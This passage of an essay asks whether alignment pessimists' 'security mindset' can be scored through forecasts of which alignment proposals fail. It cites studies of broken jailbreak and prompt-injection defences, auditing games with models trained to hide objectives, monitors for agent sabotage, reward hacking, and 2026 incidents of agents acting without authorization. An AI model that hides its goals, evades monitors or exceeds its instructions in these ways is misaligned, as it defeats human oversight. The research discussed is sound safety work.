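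This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has no right to an opinion. It is a weaker defence of near-certainty, because the fewer checks a theory has passed, the more likely its author has applied it wrongly. Ngo pointed out that the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly. Nothing Ngo requested would have tested security mindset itself, because even if expected utility theory had yielded a dozen surprising and correct predictions, anyone who had learned the theory could have made them.

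Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had concentrated on AI systems that improve themselves and had missed the more boring possibility that developers would make rapid progress by using far more computing power. He said that if he was wrong about other things, it would plausibly be in similar ways. He had relied on an assumption about where progress would come from without noticing it, which is the sort of error that the harder half of security mindset is meant to prevent.

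He also made one prediction almost in passing, saying he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars, so on a plain reading he was wrong. But he didn't say how many cars or cities would count as commercialization, so a defender could argue that the current services are too small to qualify.

### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

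In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will acquire strange preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, so they have an obvious stake in the dispute.

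They argue that a theory about how training works should predict something about the systems we already have, though they don't demand that the book produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. People could share food for many reasons, including that one, but without specific evidence of such a plan there is no reason to believe in it.

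Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch them doing so. This is hard to reconcile with their title, because if the theory implies that we should see such plots, it is testable and their observation counts against it. They argue similarly about the book's list of AI misbehaviour, which includes blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the list fits their theory of alien motives, whereas Barnett and colleagues say that it fits human motives better, so both sides treat the theory as one that evidence can support or weaken.

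Their better charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares protect the theory by claiming, after each surprise, that it was always compatible with the evidence. Proving this would require checking dated statements of the theory against the later reinterpretations, which was the aim of the comparison with Hanson. The essay doesn't quote the earlier statements.

Even if the charge is correct, it applies to a theory, not a skill. Being good at finding flaws doesn't depend on having testable theories. Someone could have an excellent record of finding flaws in security systems and also hold an untestable theory about superintelligence. A critic would need a different argument to show that "Yudkowsky has security mindset" is unfalsifiable.

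When the essay was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers replied that arguments about future machines have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. One wrote that if a person can think of a way to fool a training process, that is reason enough to worry that a smarter AI might do it. This is a fair reason to worry, but a logical argument is only as certain as its premises. Hay's premises were Hutter's own formula, whereas an argument about neural networks needs premises about what training does to them, and those need evidence.

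A reader of the repost of Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and MIRI don't deserve credit for foreseeing how current AI systems misbehave, because researchers had seen such behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that faced the goal. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track earned its reward by moving back and forth along one straight section.

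These cases show that the kind of flaw Hay found in AIXI also occurs in working systems, so his example is more relevant to practice than it first looks. They also show why a general warning that AI will exploit its reward deserves little credit, since any well-read researcher could have given it. A pessimist could still get credit by predicting that a particular future system would have the problem even after its developers believed they had fixed it.

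Another exchange on the forum was about how to bet on doom. A pessimist has no use for his winnings if everyone is dead, or if AI has made everyone so rich that money no longer matters. So one participant suggested that the sceptic pay him $1,000 immediately, and that he pay back twice as much, adjusted for interest, if the world was still carrying on normally in 2035. They discussed the odds and the risk that he wouldn't pay, and put off a final agreement. Such a bet would give the pessimist something to lose, but it wouldn't test his judgement of any alignment proposal, because the world could survive until 2035 if nobody had built a dangerous system by then.

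### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted without authorization in several real incidents. Barnett and colleagues claimed before these incidents that we rarely catch AI systems plotting against everyone, and their claim now deserves more caution. But an agent that exceeds its instructions isn't necessarily plotting. It may have been pursuing its assigned task by means that its developers failed to rule out, as the simulated cyclist did.

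lc's warning about failed predictions applies to treating these incidents as proof that the pessimists were right. Someone who said for years that AI systems would get out of control was bound to find an example eventually. To earn credit for the incidents, that person would need to have published a forecast beforehand that a neutral judge could resolve, such as that by the end of 2026 a developer would confirm that one of its agents had left the environment in which it was confined. Anyone who published such a forecast deserves credit for it, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

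How much credit a forecast earns also depends on what other people expected. If a pessimist gave such an event a 90% chance and a sceptic gave it 60%, the event favours the pessimist by a factor of only 1.5. A forecast that agents in general would misbehave is evidence of a good understanding of AI, which many people have without claiming a rare gift. To show security mindset, the forecaster would need to have looked at the safeguards around a particular system and said which one would fail, how it would fail, and which ones would hold.

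## How could predictions that alignment proposals will fail be scored?

People who judge alignment proposals could write down probabilities and compare them with what happens, as weather forecasters do. Past bets and scorecards were mostly about how fast AI would advance, so testing their judgment would require new forecasts about particular safeguards.

### Setting up the test

The organisers would fix a list of proposals before anyone makes a forecast, because if participants could choose, pessimists would pick weak proposals and optimists would pick strong ones. A mechanical rule for selecting proposals is safer, such as taking every proposal of a certain type that one conference accepts.

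Each proposal also has to be specific enough to fail. Suppose a company plans to monitor its AI agents with a second AI that reads their messages, and says that this monitor will catch at least 95% of attempts to sabotage a task. The organisers could rule that the proposal fails if, by the end of 2027, an outside team given 500 hours finds a method of sabotage that gets past the monitor more than 5% of the time. People may dispute any of these numbers, but only before they see the results.

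Each participant then gives a probability that the proposal will fail by the deadline, and says how it would fail. The explanation matters because people with security mindset are supposed to see *why* a plan will fail, which the man in lc's fingerd story did not. To stop participants from listing many possible failures and claiming credit if one occurs, the organisers can make them divide 100% among the possible outcomes. For the monitor, someone might put 40% on the agents disguising sabotage as ordinary work, 20% on the monitor cooperating with them, 10% on some other failure and 30% on no failure by the deadline.

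Defenders of the general claim would name the people they believe have security mindset. The organisers would compare the named people with alignment researchers who know as much about AI but aren't known for security mindset, and with security professionals with ordinary records. Without the alignment researchers, if the named people scored higher, that might only show that they knew more about AI. Everyone would get the same documents and number of hours.

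Outsiders then attack the proposals, and a separate panel decides which have failed. Neither group should see the forecasts. If the attackers read that a respected pessimist expects the monitor to fail in a certain way, they will look for that failure first, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. The forecasters shouldn't attack the proposals themselves for the same reason, although breaking one is good evidence of a different kind.

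Attacking a proposal takes far more work than forecasting whether it will fail, so the organisers could collect forecasts on 500 proposals and draw 100 at random to attack. SCORE, an American programme on the credibility of social science, worked on roughly this scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers forecasts for 3,000 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate the findings of 164 papers by testing the same questions on new data.

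### Why counting correct calls is not enough

If 90 out of 100 proposals fail, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time without reading any of them.

The Brier score does better because it uses the probabilities. For each proposal, take the gap between the stated probability of failure and the outcome (1 if the proposal failed, 0 if it held), square it, and average over all the proposals:

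$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If someone believes that a proposal's chance of failure is $p$ but states $q$, she should expect a score of $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. This is lowest when $q = p$, so she should expect exaggeration to worsen her score.

Tyner explains in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* that the score has three components. Uncertainty is a property of the task and is greatest when half the cases go each way. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates the two kinds of case, an ability that security mindset ought to provide. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match the actual rates. The score is the uncertainty minus the resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration.

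In this example, four judges assess the same 100 proposals. Two of them, Cora and Dan, each sort the proposals into a group of 82, of which 80 fail, and a group of 18, of which 10 fail.

| Judge | Stated chance of failure | Correct calls | Resolution | Calibration penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% for all | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 99% for all | 90 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0981 |
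| Cora | 97% for the 82, 55% for the 18 | 90 | 0.0260 | almost 0 | 0.0640 |
| Dan | 99% for the 82, 90% for the 18 | 90 | 0.0260 | 0.0215 | 0.0855 |

All four think every proposal is more likely than not to fail, so counting correct calls can't distinguish them. Ann knows only the base rate. Ben is gloomier than Ann and scores worse. Dan has a strong response bias towards "it will fail", but he discriminates exactly as well as Cora, so an organiser who looked only at his total score would underrate him. If a pessimist is like Dan, people should take his ranking of the proposals seriously and ignore his percentages.

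Forecasts of replications show the same thing with real data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which academics predicted whether 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. The participants could read the plan for each replication. Before the results were public, they answered a survey and then traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. The organisers later exchanged the tokens for money. The final price of each contract served as the group's forecast.

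About 49% of the findings replicated. The market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and the average survey answers were for 66%. The average price was 0.63, so the traders as a group had an optimistic response bias. They also showed some discrimination, since prices tended to be higher for the findings that replicated, with a correlation of 0.58.

The count of correct predictions looks even less informative within individual projects. In the economics project, the market was right about 11 of 18 findings (61%), but 11 of the 18 replicated, so predicting that every finding would replicate would have done equally well. In the oldest psychology project, 25 of 40 findings failed to replicate, so predicting failure every time would have been right 62.5% of the time, compared with 58% for the survey.

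### Name the experts first

Suppose 100 people with no skill guess whether each of 20 proposals will fail, and each proposal has an even chance of failing. Each person has a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right, so about two of the hundred will do it, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If someone then picks out those two as having security mindset, their records will look impressive but will be due to luck. On a fresh set of 20 proposals, each would again have a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right.

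This is a practical problem because people often become known as experts after their predictions come true. Those predictions can justify putting someone on the list of named people, but they can't also be used to test the claim.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, provide an example close to alignment. They showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. They also report a "ceiling" of 60%, calculated by keeping only the best researcher on each topic, but they chose those researchers by their answers to the same 45 pairs.

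The 60% figure gives no reason to think that some of the researchers were better than others. With nine pairs to a topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69%. The researchers' answers overlapped a little more than coin tosses would, which lowers the 69% somewhat, but not enough to change this conclusion. The result doesn't show that expert judgment is worthless, though, because Wen and colleagues chose a challenging set of pairs and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each.

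It also doesn't show that the task is impossible. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs whose outcomes were known, and let it consult older papers. The model correctly judged 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Written descriptions of research ideas therefore contain clues about which will work, and a judge with enough feedback can learn to use them. People who judge alignment proposals have had much less feedback.

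Even a properly scored contest can mislead if it is held only once. The Center for Open Science ran three rounds of a competition for automated methods of predicting replications. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. These counts also favor the teams, because Tyner scores each team by its best-performing model.

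### How predictable are research results?

In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts correctly predicted the outcomes of 76% and 78% of replications. These figures, reported by the Center for Open Science, are for each method's best-performing measure. Three automated methods weren't consistently effective. People can therefore predict at least some research results, so someone organising a test of alignment forecasts has no reason to assume it would produce only noise.

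The figures for natural science are lower. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, found that human experts were right about 20% of the time. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The AI models stayed near 20% however confident they were. The experts' main advantage was knowing which of their predictions to trust, which a count of right answers would not have measured. Someone with security mindset may likewise have special insight into a few proposals and none into the rest. The Brier score lets her give the base rate for most proposals and depart from it where she has a reason.

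Language models are also an inexpensive comparison group. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The models got the direction right for between 69% and 82% of the changes. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in the results, and all five models underestimated the large effects. If the people named as having security mindset couldn't predict the failure of alignment proposals better than a model that anyone can rent, it would be hard to maintain that they have a rare gift for judging those proposals.

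Bansal and colleagues also avoided a lopsided base rate. They asked for plausible changes to the program, half intended to improve it and half intended to make it worse. Many changes had the opposite of the intended effect, but a judge who always gave the same answer would still have done badly. Organisers of a similar test for alignment proposals could ask competent designers to build a hidden weakness into half of them.

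### Defences that attackers broke

Research on attacks against AI systems comes closest to the proposed test, because some researchers publish safeguards and others try to defeat them. The older work concerns adversarial examples, inputs such as photographs altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, but none offered a mathematical proof. The three researchers defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

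They tested each defence against its own paper's claim, including the paper's limit on how much an attacker could alter a picture. They could often have succeeded easily by ignoring these limits, but then the defences' creators could have complained that the rules had changed.

Forecasters need to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, because otherwise a pessimist and an optimist could both claim that the same result proved them right. One defence, for instance, consisted of training a network on adversarial examples until it learned to classify them correctly. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the network, it classified only 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, but this didn't contradict what its designers had claimed. The result would have confirmed a forecast that the defence wouldn't solve the problem, but not a forecast that the paper's claim was false.

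Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar for language models. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material, and prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions in text the model will read. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers proposing them had reported rates near zero. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

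The designers' own tests were evidently a poor guide to how well their defences would hold up, so the organisers need outsiders with plenty of time and computing power. These results also support a presumption of failure like Arbital's. But anyone who applied that presumption mechanically would have been right about seven of the nine defences in 2018 and all 12 in 2025. When every case fails, someone who gives a 100% chance of failure each time gets a perfect Brier score, and nobody can find out whether they can tell what will fail from what will work.

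Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers, which were seven years apart and covered different kinds of system. This is decent evidence that some people keep finding real flaws, as the general claim requires. It isn't evidence about prediction, because neither team published forecasts of which defences would survive. Organisers of the next such study could easily ask for forecasts before the attacks begin, and they would have results within months. However, those results would concern safeguards against hostile people rather than the AI's goals.

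### Searching blind for a planted flaw

Auditing games come closer to alignment. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

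This is a good format for testing security mindset because the organisers know the right answer and nobody has to wait for a disaster. But four teams are too few to compare kinds of people, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both problems by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess.

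An agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. A person's score would similarly depend on how well the organisers had hidden the flaws, so it would mean little unless compared with the scores of other people who had audited the same models.

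Sheshadri and colleagues allowed the agent ten guesses per model and counted a success if any was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but it would reward a human auditor for listing every familiar danger. A test of security mindset should allow one answer, with a probability attached, and include some models with no planted flaw so that an auditor who always reports a flaw loses points. Those models might still have other flaws, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks of the model they started from, so the panel would have to investigate each unexpected report before marking it wrong.

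Auditors examine a finished model, but the skill in dispute is seeing the flaw in a plan. The organisers could test that skill more directly by showing participants the training plan and collecting their forecasts before training the model.

### If no proposal is known to be sound

A test can measure false alarms only if some of the proposals in it hold. Narrower claims sometimes do, as the 2018 defence did, although a pessimist could fairly say that nobody knows of a sound complete solution to alignment.

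The organisers can also avoid the problem by asking which of two proposals will fail first. A participant who thinks every proposal will fail still has to choose, so a response bias can't help him. Someone with no insight will be right half the time. Wen and colleagues used pairs of research ideas, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that learned to forecast success from the same kind of comparison.

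Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a person can pick the weaker proposal 65% of the time. If the test has 20 pairs and the pass mark is 15, she has only about a one in four chance of passing. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 61, she has about an 83% chance, while someone who guesses has a 2% chance.

A proposal that hasn't failed yet may still fail, so the panel can never show that a proposal is sound, only that it survived a given amount of attack until a given date. Forecasters can account for this by giving a probability of failure by each of several dates. A pessimist might give a 20% chance of failure by the end of 2027, 60% by 2029 and 95% by 2036, and the organisers could score him at each date. If he says only that the proposal must fail eventually, they can't score his forecast.

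The panel may also misjudge some outcomes. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion, and a single team's attack on a proposal could be just as inconclusive. Such mistakes tend to make a skilled forecaster look more like a guesser, so several teams should attack each proposal independently. This is expensive, but forecasts can't replace the attacks. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the forecasts had some value but that running the replication was much more informative.

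### What present systems can show

No such test can cover the failures that Yudkowsky fears most, since a safeguard could survive every attack on today's models and then fail against a system more capable than people. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their models, which were deliberately given bad behaviour, may be easier to audit than models in which it arose unintentionally.

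The organisers can at least test how well people foresee the effects of growing capability. Yudkowsky predicts that training that makes a weak system accept correction will stop working in a stronger one. Developers keep releasing stronger systems, so participants could study how ten safeguards perform on this year's models and forecast which will stop working on next year's. Someone who repeatedly picked the right ones would have shown an ability much closer to the one Yudkowsky claims than someone with a record of breaking software.

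Even if a forecaster correctly predicted which current alignment proposals would fail, how far to trust her about superhuman systems would depend on whether that ability carries over. An observer who was certain she could judge current proposals might think there was only a 50% chance that her ability extends to superhuman systems, but that is still far more confidence than most people would place in a stranger. Her success wouldn't by itself establish that AI will cause a disaster, since that also depends on how likely training is to produce a hostile system.

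Her success would support the claim about her and the claim that the skill exists. It would not show that the skill is rare, and if a third of the comparison groups did as well as she did, their results would be evidence that it isn't.

If the named people instead did no better than the other alignment researchers on 100 pairs, that would be strong evidence against their having a large advantage in judging present proposals, though they might still have a small one. A defender could reply that security mindset only shows in judgments about superhuman systems. That is consistent, but it gives up most of the evidence for the skill, since Coral's passwords and Hay's objection to AIXI both concern flaws that ordinary people can check. The defender would also have to explain why he let the test go ahead. To prevent such a reply after the results are in, the organisers could ask both sides to write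 down, before the first attack, what they would conclude from each possible result.

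## Is the skill applied to pessimistic arguments as strictly as to optimistic ones?

In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral describes the harder half of security mindset as asking what happens if part of one's own reasoning is wrong. That description isn't limited to hopeful reasoning. An argument that AI will kill everyone also rests on assumptions, and someone with the skill should look for the weak ones.

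Coral's exercise of writing down what one believes could also be applied to pessimistic arguments. Near the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky drafts such a sentence for a future AI. The stated belief is that although some settings of a neural network would work out how to kill the programmers, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those settings in training, will only reach a region that contains none of them. He says the sentence still needs work. A pessimist who did the exercise would have to write something very similar, such as "I believe that gradient descent will reach a region where nearly every setting produces a system that kills people." Both sentences are claims about where training leads, and critics say that pessimists examine the first much more strictly than the second.

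### A million to one

John Maxwell made an early version of this complaint in his 2017 comments. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral puts the odds against Mr. Topaz building secure drones at 1,000,000 to 1. She says a few tactful tips might make his chances five times better, but the odds against him would still be 200,000 to 1, which rounds to 0.0%. Maxwell asked whether she thought she could make a million predictions like this and get only one wrong. He wrote that the people he would trust to write secure software are more sceptical of themselves and allow more for the possibility that their model is wrong.

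Arithmetic supports him. Coral has never met Topaz and admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. If there is a 1% chance that Amber did, and the real Topaz would then have a 10% chance of success, that possibility alone gives the project a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. This is a thousand times more than Coral allows.

In Coral's defence, she is a fictional character explaining how odds work, and the number isn't Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Her advice to Amber also holds after the correction, because one chance in 1,000 is still a very poor bet.

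Coral also understands that each added assumption makes a scenario less likely. When Amber proposes to assume that everything Coral says is false, because otherwise Amber can't win, Coral warns that unlikely assumptions build up fast and that Amber will end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Long arguments for catastrophe have the same problem. If an argument has five steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 59% likely. At 80% per step, it is 33% likely.

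Pessimists reply that catastrophe could happen by many routes, so it doesn't depend on any one chain of steps. They add that people who split a conclusion into stages tend to underestimate the probability of each stage. Either reply may be correct, but both need to be checked. The second is especially convenient for pessimists, because they can use it against any low estimate reached this way.

### Later versions of the charge

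Barnett and colleagues object to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the behaviour of present AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour poor evidence of an AI's motives, because its developers trained it until it acted that way. Yet they count blackmail and cheating as evidence for their theory of alien motives.

Treating pessimistic and optimistic arguments differently can be legitimate. Suppose a system with good motives behaves well in 99% of conversations and a system with bad motives in 95%. One good conversation then favours good motives by a factor of only 1.04, while one bad conversation favours bad motives by a factor of five. However, if the conversations are independent, about 39 good ones offset one bad one, and people have had many millions of conversations with these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the conversations aren't independent, since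 a system that hides its motives will hide them every time. But a system that good at hiding wouldn't let anyone catch it blackmailing people, so this answer also weakens the bad conversations as evidence for the kind of system they fear most.

Another critic thinks people who argue about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. If there is some pressure for AI systems to pursue goals independently, they soon assume systems that do so to an extreme degree. If a regulation wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they treat it as worthless. Coral wouldn't let Amber say a password was "too hard" to guess without saying how hard. A pessimist who says a pressure is strong enough to cause disaster should likewise have to say how strong it is.

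Some forecasters attribute the weaker scrutiny of pessimistic arguments to selection rather than carelessness. People who find the case for catastrophe ridiculous usually work on something else, so hardly anyone spends years developing the best objections to it. The forecasters compare this to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists outnumber their full-time opponents and have an answer ready for most objections. A fair-minded reader may therefore find one side's arguments better developed for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. The forecasters acknowledge that this doesn't refute the case for catastrophe, since defenders of evolution also had readier answers than creationists did.

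Some pessimists move directly from security mindset to a probability. The essay *P(doom|AGI) is high* begins by claiming that anyone who applies security mindset, or Murphy's law (whatever can go wrong will go wrong), to alignment should quickly see that it is very difficult. It lists four unsolved components of the problem and points out that an approach that helps with one or two of them leaves the rest. This is a useful checklist for a designer. But the essay's title is a claim about probability, and Murphy's law doesn't indicate how often things go wrong.

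*Success without dignity* sketches how developers might avoid catastrophe, and warns that the sketch "won't have security mindset, to say the least", because it is easy to name ways each step could fail. That warning is fair, but a reader could just as easily name ways a story of catastrophe might not come true.

### Why designers presume failure

The best defence of uneven scrutiny is that safety claims and claims of danger have different logical forms. Arbital illustrates this with a scheme logicians use to classify statements by their use of "there is" and "for every". The bridge engineer's claim is only that there is a design that stands up. The cryptographer's claim has a second part:

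$$\text{There is a design } d \text{ such that, for every attack } a,\ d \text{ withstands } a.$$

Logicians call statements of the first form Σ1 and those of the second form Σ2. Producing a cipher doesn't show that it is secure, because the next attack might break it. Even a thousand failed attacks are only evidence that the cipher is probably safe, whereas one successful attack proves that it isn't. So it makes sense for the cryptographer to spend her time looking for flaws.

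Arbital adds that, given the poor record of earlier alignment proposals, someone who asks "How does this break?" is starting "by trying to rationalize a true answer". It is unusually candid in calling this habit rationalization. If people are going to rationalize anyway, they may as well lean towards the conclusion that is usually right. But the habit helps only when that conclusion *is* right, so anyone who applies it to a new question needs separate reasons to expect failure there.

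A designer also doesn't have to think a failure is likely before fixing it. In one of Arbital's examples, an engineer discovers that a space probe's software will crash if seven planets line up perfectly. NASA would fix the bug without debating how likely that is, because the software isn't supposed to crash at all. Arbital applies the same standard to AI with its Omni Test. An AI that would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything fails the test, and its makers should design a different one. Failing is a good reason to change the design, but it doesn't show how likely the original AI was to hurt anyone, since nobody was going to give it unlimited power.

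The same logic creates a problem for confident pessimists. If they deny that any secure design exists, they are claiming that every design has an attack that breaks it. This too is a claim about every case, and one secure design would refute it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a claim about everyone who might build it. Pessimists usually mean something weaker, that a safe design may be possible but developers won't find and use it in time. This is more reasonable, but it is a prediction about people and companies, and the difference between Σ1 and Σ2 gives us no reason to presume it is true.

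### When the rule and the estimate differ

Suppose a reviewer considers 100 AI systems and correctly thinks that each has a 10% chance of failing badly. A system that works is worth one unit, and one that fails costs 100. The expected value of approving a system is

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1,$$

so she should reject it. She would break even if the chance of failure were one in 101, so a sensible rule is to reject every system until its developers show that the chance is below about 1%. Under this rule she rejects all 100 systems, although about 90 of them would have worked, and she has done nothing wrong.

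Now suppose she comes to believe that every system she rejects is 99% likely to fail. Her expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.88, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. Her decisions haven't changed, so anyone who looked only at her decisions would miss the mistake.

The mistake does harm when rejecting a system is also risky. Suppose that whenever she rejects one, a careless rival releases another that has a 30% chance of failing. Rejection then has an expected value of −29.3, which is worse than approving the first system, even though that system is bad. If she believes the first system is 99% likely to fail, she will reject it and get the worse result. Presuming failure works well for someone who can safely say no. Someone choosing between two dangers needs to know how large each one is, and a false alarm can then do as much harm as a missed flaw.

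*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, separates several reasons for assuming the worst, two of which he had caught himself confusing. The first is that something may be working against you. An AI with bad goals will look for gaps in its overseers' checks, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. The second is that a process may be likely to produce something bad even though it isn't aimed at doing so. Gradient descent, for example, isn't a search for systems that will kill people. If all the systems it might produce are equally likely, the chance of getting a dangerous one is the share that are dangerous, whether that is half or one in 1,000.

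"One flaw sinks it" is therefore good advice about containing a hostile AI, but it isn't evidence about how likely training is to produce one. Some researchers argue that most of the systems that training could find are misaligned. Shlegeris says that when someone calls this far-fetched, the two sides should argue about what proportion are misaligned.

A third reason is convenience. Cryptographers designing a way to communicate privately assume that a spy reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. They don't believe the assumption is true, so someone who accuses them of being too pessimistic has mistaken their choice of which problem to solve for a prediction.

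Shlegeris's last relevant reason is that extra work does the most good in scenarios where catastrophe is about as likely as not. Suppose that progress on alignment changes the odds of catastrophe by a constant factor, as Coral assumes when she says that tips would multiply Topaz's chances. If the chance of catastrophe is $p$, a little extra progress reduces it by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and about 25 times smaller at 1% or 99%. Researchers should therefore study scenarios worse than they expect if they think catastrophe is unlikely, and better ones if they think it is likely, so a person who spends all day on terrible scenarios may be an optimist.

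A commenter on MIRI's second dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, used banking to show how security experts' advice can differ from an estimate of likely losses. The commenter wrote that identity thieves know most people's card details, and that banks spend much less on the problem than security experts recommend. If the experts' alarm were a forecast, the financial system would be close to collapse. But fraud is a tiny part of the banks' costs, and they could survive unless it grew perhaps a hundredfold. Someone replied that many small holes should make us unsure whether the losses will grow, which is a good reason to take a larger loss seriously but not to expect one.

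### Experiments on uneven scrutiny

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) studied whether people examine unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones. 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty each read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods between readers, so the same method supported deterrence for some readers and counted against it for others. Each side thought the study it agreed with was more convincing and better conducted. Both sides also reported that their views had become more extreme.

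Later work has cast doubt on that last result. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments, one modelled on the death-penalty study, and finds no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further from it. The finding of uneven ratings has better support. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combines 51 experiments and finds that American liberals and conservatives favoured agreeable information to a similar degree. If AI is like politics in this respect, we should expect optimists to have the same fault.

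In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found much the same with arguments about gun control and affirmative action, even though they had asked participants to be even-handed. The bias was stronger in those who knew most about politics. This is a warning for experts in every field, because people who are good at finding flaws can more easily find an objection when they want one.

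Some of this unevenness is rational. If I have good grounds for thinking a conclusion is false, an argument for it probably contains a mistake, and I may reasonably look harder for it. Lord and colleagues made a similar allowance, but thought people went wrong when they judged the evidence by their theory and then used that judgment to strengthen the theory. The reviewer of critics had to avoid the same double counting.

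Two of those three psychologists later helped find a promising remedy. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston told some people to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias, while telling people to be fair and unbiased did not. An alignment researcher could easily ask whether an argument for catastrophe would still seem sound if it had concluded that AI would be safe.

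Training people to be suspicious may not help them tell good arguments from bad. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games that teach players the tricks behind misinformation. It measured players' ability to tell true news from false (discrimination) separately from their tendency to call news false whether or not it was (response bias). When the true and false news items were comparable, the games increased that tendency but didn't improve players' ability to tell the two apart.

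This result is in dispute. Simchon and colleagues (2025), who include one of the developers of *Bad News*, similarly analyzed a larger set of experiments on this kind of training and concluded that it does improve discrimination. The disagreement may partly reflect which kinds of training and news items each team included. Either way, if a course in security mindset used only flawed designs as exercises, the students' results couldn't show which of the two effects it had.

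These experiments show that intelligence, knowledge and a sincere wish to be fair aren't enough to rule out bias. None of the experiments recruited people known for security mindset, so they can't show that the pessimists are biased.

### A test with matched arguments

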